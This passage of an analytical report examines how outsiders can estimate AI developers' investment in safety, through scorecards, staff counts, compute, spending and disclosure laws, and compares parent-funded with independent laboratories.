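Missing information probably mattered more. xAI dropped from C to D in Information Sharing and from D to F in Governance and Accountability, which together account for at least a third of its total fall. Both grades depend partly on the survey, which xAI did not return in 2026. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for Information Sharing, worth up to 0.07 points with equal weights. The answers are also evidence for other indicators, and 16 of the 34 questions are about whistleblowing, which is part of the governance domain.

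Meta's case fits this explanation. It answered the survey in 2026 after skipping it in Winter 2025, and it was the only company whose score rose. But Z.ai answered both times and still lost 0.24 points, so answering does not prevent a lower score. The change in rank shows at most that the panel had less reason to credit xAI in June 2026 than seven months earlier. It does not show that xAI had cut its safety staff or spending.

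### The institute's limitations and its campaign

The institute acknowledges most of these problems. It has trouble telling poor transparency from poor safety work because companies control what they disclose. It cannot verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also accepts that the Index may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document, and that letting reviewers set their own weights makes the grades less consistent.

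It advises readers to treat safety test results in the Current Harms domain as a minimum. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm" because the tests miss effects such as psychological crises among chatbot users.

The institute also uses the Index to campaign. The summary of the Winter 2025 edition lists creating "reputational pressure" on companies as an aim. Much of that pressure comes from press coverage. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) compared the results to a report card that companies would not want to put on the fridge. The institute's own announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), presented five companies' participation in the survey as a win for transparency.

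The institute's campaigning and grading overlap most clearly in one Information Sharing indicator, which records whether a company has endorsed the institute's own statement of October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. A company could do excellent safety research and still reject such a ban. The chief executive of Z.ai signed the statement, and nobody from Alibaba did. With equal weights, the indicator is worth up to 0.07 points, which is more than the 0.01 points by which Z.ai finished ahead of Alibaba.

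Another indicator covers companies' positions on AI safety laws. The institute considers lobbying relevant to whether a company acts responsibly. That view is defensible, but outsiders can't use a company's lobbying to estimate the resources it puts into safety.

The institute has some safeguards against its influence. It chooses the companies, indicators and evidence but leaves the grades to outside experts, who volunteered for the Winter 2025 edition. It selects these experts partly for having no conflicts of interest, and they can ignore any indicator they find irrelevant. It also publishes the evidence, so readers can check it and reach their own conclusions.

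These measures don't make the panel neutral about AI policy. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. People who worry about advanced AI are more likely to become experts in its risks, so a panel with the right expertise may tend to grade strictly. This probably affects the grades more than the ranking, because strict reviewers would be strict with every company.

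Rating Chinese companies fairly has also been difficult for the Index. They make fewer voluntary safety commitments than American companies, partly because they deal with regulators differently. Since Winter 2025, the institute has given reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain. This may have created a new problem, because the institute says the 2026 ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulations rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

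### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

Two other scorecards cover less ground. SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks. It examines how a company identifies risks, measures them against set limits, reduces them, and assigns responsibility for them. A company with a small safety team could score well if its framework is thorough. SaferAI still maintains the ratings and updated them in July 2026.

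Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch assessed what leading companies were doing to avert catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It came closer to measuring safety effort because it tracked safety research as well as policies. When the institute published its Summer 2026 edition, Stein-Perlman had not updated the site since 15 September 2025. A companion site on companies' claims about their models' safety was last updated on 1 September 2025. Neither site covers anything companies did in 2026, including the new frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

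Agreement between these scorecards and the Index would be weak confirmation because they share evidence. The four indicators in the Index's Safety Frameworks domain follow SaferAI's categories, and SaferAI gave the institute the evidence behind its own ratings. The Index's list of safety papers began as AI Lab Watch's list. The reviewers add their own judgement, so agreement suggests that different people read the same documents in a similar way, but it can't correct for anything missing from them. If a company had 100 safety researchers who published nothing, all three scorecards would tend to underrate it.

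Disagreement can be more useful. If SaferAI and the institute's reviewers ranked two frameworks differently, a reader could check the texts to find out why.

Independent confirmation would require other evidence, such as staff interviews or internal records like those METR examined at Anthropic. An evaluator with that access could check whether a company follows its framework and how many people work on carrying it out.

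## Comparing developers that are funded differently

If 2% of staff at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic worked on safety, the two companies could still be making very different efforts. Google's salespeople, lawyers and security engineers also serve Google DeepMind, while Anthropic has to hire its own. Ownership affects who is counted in the total, who is counted as safety staff and how much a company publishes. These effects bias the comparison in different directions, so no single correction removes them all.

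### Who belongs in the total

A hypothetical laboratory funded by its parent company has 6,000 employees, 100 of whom are safety researchers, so its safety share is 1.7%. But only 1,500 employees work on frontier models, and the safety researchers are 6.7% of that group. The table compares this laboratory with two other hypothetical developers that have the same staff on frontier models.

| | Parent-funded, with a science programme | Parent-funded, no science programme | Independent |
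|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Other staff on frontier models | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Scientists in other fields | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Sales, finance and other staff | 500 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Total | 6,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Safety share of all staff | 1.7% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Safety share of frontier-model staff | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Compared with an independent developer's, a parent-funded developer's safety share looks too low if the developer runs a large science programme and too high if the parent employs most of the salespeople. Both conditions apply to Google DeepMind, and outsiders don't know which has the larger effect.

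Estimates of Google DeepMind's total staff also differ. The Information's *Google DeepMind* (2025), an organisation chart, gives about 5,600 in March 2025. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026) estimates 4,013 a year later. The laboratory probably didn't shrink by a quarter, since Revelio Labs also estimates that its staff more than doubled between 2023 and 2026. Revelio Labs' figure is for DeepMind Technologies Ltd., the British company, and may leave out people who name Google as their employer.

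The next table divides the two available safety counts by several totals. The counts are McAleese's 30 and the 40 or more that a reader of that survey suggested. The total of 1,400 is a guess based on the one-in-four ratio from the imaginary laboratory.

| Total | People | With 30 safety staff | With 40 safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at staff on frontier models | 1,400 | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Revelio Labs, March 2026 | 4,013 | 0.7% | 1.0% |
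| The Information, March 2025 | 5,600 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| All of Alphabet, 2024 | About 183,000 | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The choice of total matters far more here than the choice of safety count. Both safety counts are also narrow. According to *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, Google DeepMind's main team for severe harms works on alignment, including interpretability, and on the company's framework for dangerous capabilities. Staff who deal with other harms, such as abusive images, would mostly work elsewhere in Google DeepMind or Google.

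The boundary between Google and Google DeepMind may also be moving. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations without the title of chief executive, and he reports directly to Google's chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, quotes engineers who thought Google was partly absorbing the laboratory. Google disputed that power was shifting to its headquarters and said Google DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. If Google moves teams across the boundary, the safety share will change even if everyone keeps doing the same work.

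### Safety work outside the laboratory

Counting only a laboratory's staff understates broad safety work, because the parent company's staff do some of it. It has little effect on estimates of narrow safety research, which laboratories mostly do themselves.

Suppose the imaginary laboratory has 160 people in broad safety work, and its parent has 2,000 security engineers and moderators who spend a tenth of their time on the laboratory's models. That adds 200 FTEs and brings the count to 360. An estimator could instead add the number of people the laboratory would have to hire to replace the parent's staff if it stood alone. That might be 300 instead of 200, because a separate company would need its own night shifts and specialists. The first method measures the work the parent's staff do for the laboratory, and the second measures the hiring the laboratory avoids. Either would be reasonable,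 but a comparison has to use the same method for every developer.

Google's security is one example of a service whose value is hard to assign. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, Rohin Shah says many outside evaluators probably can't protect sensitive information as well as Google can. He gives this as a reason Google DeepMind might not want to share its tests of whether AI models can help with weapons of mass destruction. An independent developer would have to build or buy equally good protection.

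#### Microsoft's 400 people

Microsoft has published more about its safety staffing than most parent companies, but its figures illustrate how hard company-wide numbers are to use. In May 2023 it had nearly 350 people working on "responsible AI", 129 of them full time, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023). A year later Microsoft reported more than 400, over half of them full time. They worked in research, policy, engineering, sales and other functions, so the count may include some work that falls outside even a broad definition of safety.

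Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) converted the 400 staff into about 300 FTEs, divided that by an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees in March 2023, and concluded that at most 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce worked on responsible AI. With 201 full-time staff, the other 199 would each have to spend half their time on it to reach 300 FTEs. If they spent a tenth, the total would be about 221 FTEs, or 3.1% of the AI workforce and 0.1% of Microsoft's whole workforce of about 221,000.

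The growth from 350 to 400 also came partly from existing employees rather than new hires, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024). Microsoft says part of the growth came from its "Responsible AI Champions", employees who help their own departments follow its rules. More than 50 people became champions in 2023, so they could in principle account for all of the growth. The rise in full-time staff, from 129 to more than 200, is better evidence that Microsoft increased its effort, although some of those people may have moved from similar work under another name.

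Outsiders can't easily extend the series. The governance pages of Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describe who belongs to the responsible AI community but don't give a headcount, and neither does the section on people in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). The 2026 report does count activities: nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in a year, more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses, and over 100 operations in which staff attacked Microsoft's own systems to find flaws. These figures help track the workload, but the time each review takes could range from an hour to a month.

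Some of this work benefits an independent developer. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and, according to its 2025 report, reviewed every flagship model it added to that service. It also offers customers its own content filters. Counting only OpenAI's employees therefore leaves out some of the work that makes OpenAI's models safer in use, just as counting only Google DeepMind's employees leaves out some of the work done elsewhere in Google.

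#### Alibaba's two teams

Alibaba's Qwen model team and its security team share the safety work. Their sizes aren't public, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the model team has 400 people, including 20 in safety, and the security team has 1,000 people who together contribute 30 FTEs to Qwen.

The model team alone has a safety share of 5%. Adding the 30 FTEs to both the safety count and the total gives 50 out of 430, or 11.6%. Adding the whole security team to the total instead gives 50 out of 1,400, or 3.6%. Of the three, the 11.6% figure best measures broad safety work on Qwen, because it counts only the part of the security team that works on the models. For narrow safety research, 5% may be closer, provided the 20 people are researchers.

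#### Chips and pay

Sharing a parent company's chips affects estimates in dollars more than estimates of compute. Google designs its own AI chips, while an independent developer that rents chips also pays the cloud company's profit margin. If an hour of chip time costs Google $1 and an independent developer $2, a million hours of safety experiments cost $1 million at Google DeepMind and $2 million at the other company. Google DeepMind's safety spending then looks too low, although both companies do the same amount of work. The price difference doesn't affect safety's share of compute, measured in chip-hours of equal power.

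Pay in shares can have the opposite effect. Nolan reports that engineers were leaving Google DeepMind for companies that had not yet gone public, hoping that shares would make them rich. Under US accounting rules, a company normally records such pay at the shares' value on the day it grants them. If the price then triples, the employee gains but the recorded cost stays the same. A fast-growing independent developer can therefore attract a researcher at a lower recorded cost than an established parent company can, which makes the independent developer's safety spending look low for the staff it has.

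### What silence means

Anthropic has reasons to publish both high and low figures. It recruits people who care about safety, and its answer to the Future of Life Institute's question about safety teams refers to its "mission and origin as a safety research lab". But investors may see safety as a cost. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tries to combine a grand mission with the tone of an ordinary company in its prospectus, and plays down both the dangers of AI and what it would give up to avoid them. The 6% compute figure came out a month before that filing. It is unlikely to be exaggerated because its definition is narrow, but it covers only one week, and Anthropic could have chosen a convenient one.

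Google DeepMind has no separate shareholders to reassure. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Shah calls Google "very paranoid" about anything it says it is doing, because it wants to be sure it can keep doing it. His example is the company's first framework for dangerous capabilities, which avoided the word "commit" and which critics considered weak. Shah trusts Google's statements more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's for this reason, though he works there, so his comparison isn't neutral. Google's caution could explain missing figures regardless of the size of its safety team. Shah also told Wiblin that the company had a safety team well before he joined and didn't need to spend that money.

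A rough comparison using the Future of Life Institute's survey suggests that withholding a safety headcount is very weak evidence of a small research effort. Of the five companies that responded, only Z.ai gave a number of safety staff, and it had no safety papers on the institute's list. The other four had between 9 and 46 each.

A developer that publishes neither a headcount nor safety papers is a different case. Suppose an outsider initially thinks that a developer is equally likely to have a small or a large safety team. The outsider also assumes that 80% of developers with small teams publish no headcount and 90% publish no safety papers, compared with 60% and 10% of those with large teams. These percentages are invented.

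| Evidence | Chance that the team is small |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| No headcount | 57% |
| No headcount and no safety papers | 92% |

The 57% is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6). Multiplying in the chances of publishing no papers gives 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.06), or 92%. This calculation assumes the two kinds of silence are independent. If a company keeps everything secret as a matter of policy, the second kind adds less evidence and the true chance is lower than 92%.

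DeepSeek, which had no outside funding until June 2026, fits the last row. It didn't return the survey, has published no safety framework, and has no papers on the institute's list. It does release its models and publish detailed reports on how it trains them, so general secrecy doesn't explain this well. A company that shares so much about capabilities and almost nothing about safety research probably does little of it. That conclusion doesn't extend to broad safety work, because Chinese rules require companies to control the output of their public chatbots, and DeepSeek could have many people on that task without mentioning them.

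### What the law makes developers disclose

If the law required every developer to publish the same safety figures, differences in their incentives would matter much less. None of the main disclosure rules in the United States or the European Union is known to require this.

#### Securities law

Companies with publicly traded shares in the United States have to report their total research and development expenses, but they don't have to separate safety from the rest. They also have to describe their workforce, including the number of employees and any staffing measures that managers use to run the business, if this information is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company that used a safety staffing target to run its business might therefore have to disclose the target, but it doesn't have to set one.

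The materiality test tends to hide safety work at large parent companies. At $1 million to $1.6 million each, 40 safety researchers would cost Alphabet $40 million to $64 million a year, about 0.1% of its 2024 research and development expenses. Chip time would add to that, but probably not enough to matter to investors. Anthropic's lawyers would find it harder to call its safety spending immaterial, because safety research may have taken 2.5% of operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026 and safety is part of the company's legal purpose.

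A company also takes less legal risk by withholding a number than by publishing a wrong one. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main antifraud rule over pure silence, though they can sue if an omission makes a company's statements misleading. Private companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek don't have to file public annual reports in the United States.

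#### State laws

California's legislature describes SB 53 as mainly about transparency (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law applies its strictest duties to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. Affiliated companies' revenue counts toward this threshold, so a laboratory that earns little itself can qualify through its parent.

The main disclosure section, reproduced in Counsel Stack (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it handles ten matters, including tests for catastrophic risks, security, the use of outside assessors and internal governance. With each new model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

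None of these duties requires a company to give figures for safety staff, spending or compute. A company could describe its internal governance in full without saying how many people carry it out. If it included a headcount, it could redact the figure in the published version where necessary to protect a trade secret, but it would have to explain the redaction and keep the original for five years.

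The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. This should make published safety figures more reliable. But it may also discourage companies from publishing any voluntarily, since they could break the ban by doing so and can usually avoid that risk by not disclosing their staffing.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. While the bill was awaiting the governor's signature, MultiState (2025) described it as similar to SB 53. The final law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither requirement obliges developers to disclose their safety headcount or budget.

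Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Even if a company published no headcount, an audit could help outsiders by checking any staffing commitments in its framework, such as a promise that 20 people would monitor its models around the clock. This would not work for a company whose framework made no such commitments.

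#### The European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to addressing safety resources directly. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give the people responsible for severe risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The code doesn't define "appropriate" as a number or percentage, or require companies to publish the amounts. It is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

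The code's transparency chapter covers models, not safety budgets. Microsoft says it met the transparency obligations for its image generator MAI-Image-1 by publishing a summary of the training data and a model card, which describes the model and its limits.

### How each method fares

The table shows the likely error in each kind of estimate. The benchmark is safety's share of all effort on frontier models, including work that a parent company does for its laboratory. Anthropic and Z.ai are the publicly listed independent developers, and OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek are the private ones.

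| Method | Parent-funded | Listed independent | Private independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow research as a share of all staff | Too low, especially with a large science programme | Too low, because the total includes sales and support | Too low for OpenAI; unavailable for Mistral and DeepSeek |
| Broad safety work as a share of all staff | Too low, because the parent's staff are missing | Too low, but by less | Too low for OpenAI; unavailable for Mistral and DeepSeek |
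| Share of job postings | Too high next to an independent developer, because many sales jobs are missing | Too low during a sales hiring drive | Too low during a sales hiring drive |
| Share of papers | Too high, though science papers reduce the error | Too high for Anthropic, which keeps most capabilities research private | Too high for OpenAI; possibly too low for DeepSeek, which publishes capabilities research |
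| Share of compute | Unavailable | Too low for Anthropic, which leaves out mixed work; unavailable for Z.ai | Unavailable |
| Share of spending | Unavailable | Too low for Anthropic, for the same reason; unavailable for Z.ai | Unavailable |

The table has no row for scorecards because a grade isn't a share of anything. A parent company can still lower its laboratory's grade, without affecting the research, by limiting what the laboratory publishes.

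Compute and spending are the two most informative measures, but outsiders can use them for only one developer. No parent-funded developer has published a comparable figure, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's 6% of research compute is higher or lower than Google DeepMind's share. Staff and paper counts cover both types of developer but are the most distorted.

### Which comparisons hold up

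A gap between two developers is convincing if it's larger than the combined errors in the estimates. For narrow research staff, the two totals for Google DeepMind differ by a factor of 1.4, and McAleese's survey may have missed up to half of the researchers, a factor of 2. Together these could change a safety share by a factor of 2.8. A gap smaller than about threefold therefore means little, and comparisons of broad safety work need an even larger margin because of shared services.

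McAleese's counts of 40 researchers at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind fail this test because the reader's correction to 40 or more at Google DeepMind removes the gap. The difference between 40 people at Google DeepMind and two or three at xAI passes easily, because even if xAI had six, Google DeepMind would still have nearly seven times as many.

The Future of Life Institute's list of safety papers supports similar conclusions, since it applies the same definition of a safety paper to every company. Anthropic has 46 papers on the list and Google DeepMind has 40, which is too close to rank the two by effort. Both have clearly published more safety research than Mistral and DeepSeek, which have no papers on the list.

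Following one company over time avoids many of these problems, as long as the company's boundaries stay fixed. Google DeepMind grew by 124% in the two years to March 2025 according to The Information, and by 109% from 2023 to 2026 according to Revelio Labs. Their headcounts differ, but both show the company roughly doubling. But The Information's starting figure of 2,500 predates the merger with Google Brain in April 2023, so some of the growth was existing Google employees moving into the new organisation. If the safety team had stayed at 40 throughout, its share of staff would have fallen from 1.6% to 0.7%, partly because of a merger that took nobody off safety work.

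### Why funding can't be singled out as the cause

Even perfect figures for all nine developers on the institute's scorecard couldn't show that the type of funding affects how much a developer invests in safety. The four parent-funded developers have 53 safety papers on the institute's list, an average of 13.3 each. The five independent developers have 74, an average of 14.8. Randomly dividing the nine developers into groups of four and five would produce a difference in averages at least this large 92% of the time.

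Each average depends heavily on one company. Without Google DeepMind, the parent-funded average drops to 4.3, and without Anthropic, the independent average drops to 7. Counting xAI as independent reverses the order, even though it has no papers on the list, because the parent-funded average rises to 17.7 and the independent average falls to 12.3. xAI was a stand-alone company for most of the period the list covers (2023 to May 2026).

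A larger gap wouldn't settle the question either, because the companies differ in many other ways. Anthropic's founders set it up to work on safety, and Shah says safety was also one of the reasons Hassabis founded DeepMind, years before Google bought it. Three of the nine are Chinese and face different rules and expectations. Some are much larger or older than others. With only nine companies, an analyst can't hold all these factors constant and still have enough cases to compare.

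A change in one company's funding is more informative than a comparison between companies, because the founders and history stay the same. Analysts could study Anthropic's listing in November 2026 this way, provided the company keeps publishing its compute split under the July definition. But New York's law takes effect six weeks after the listing, and the price of compute and the timing of training runs could also alter the split. To attribute a change to the new shareholders, an analyst would need several measurements from before the listing and several from after it, and Anthropic has published only one.
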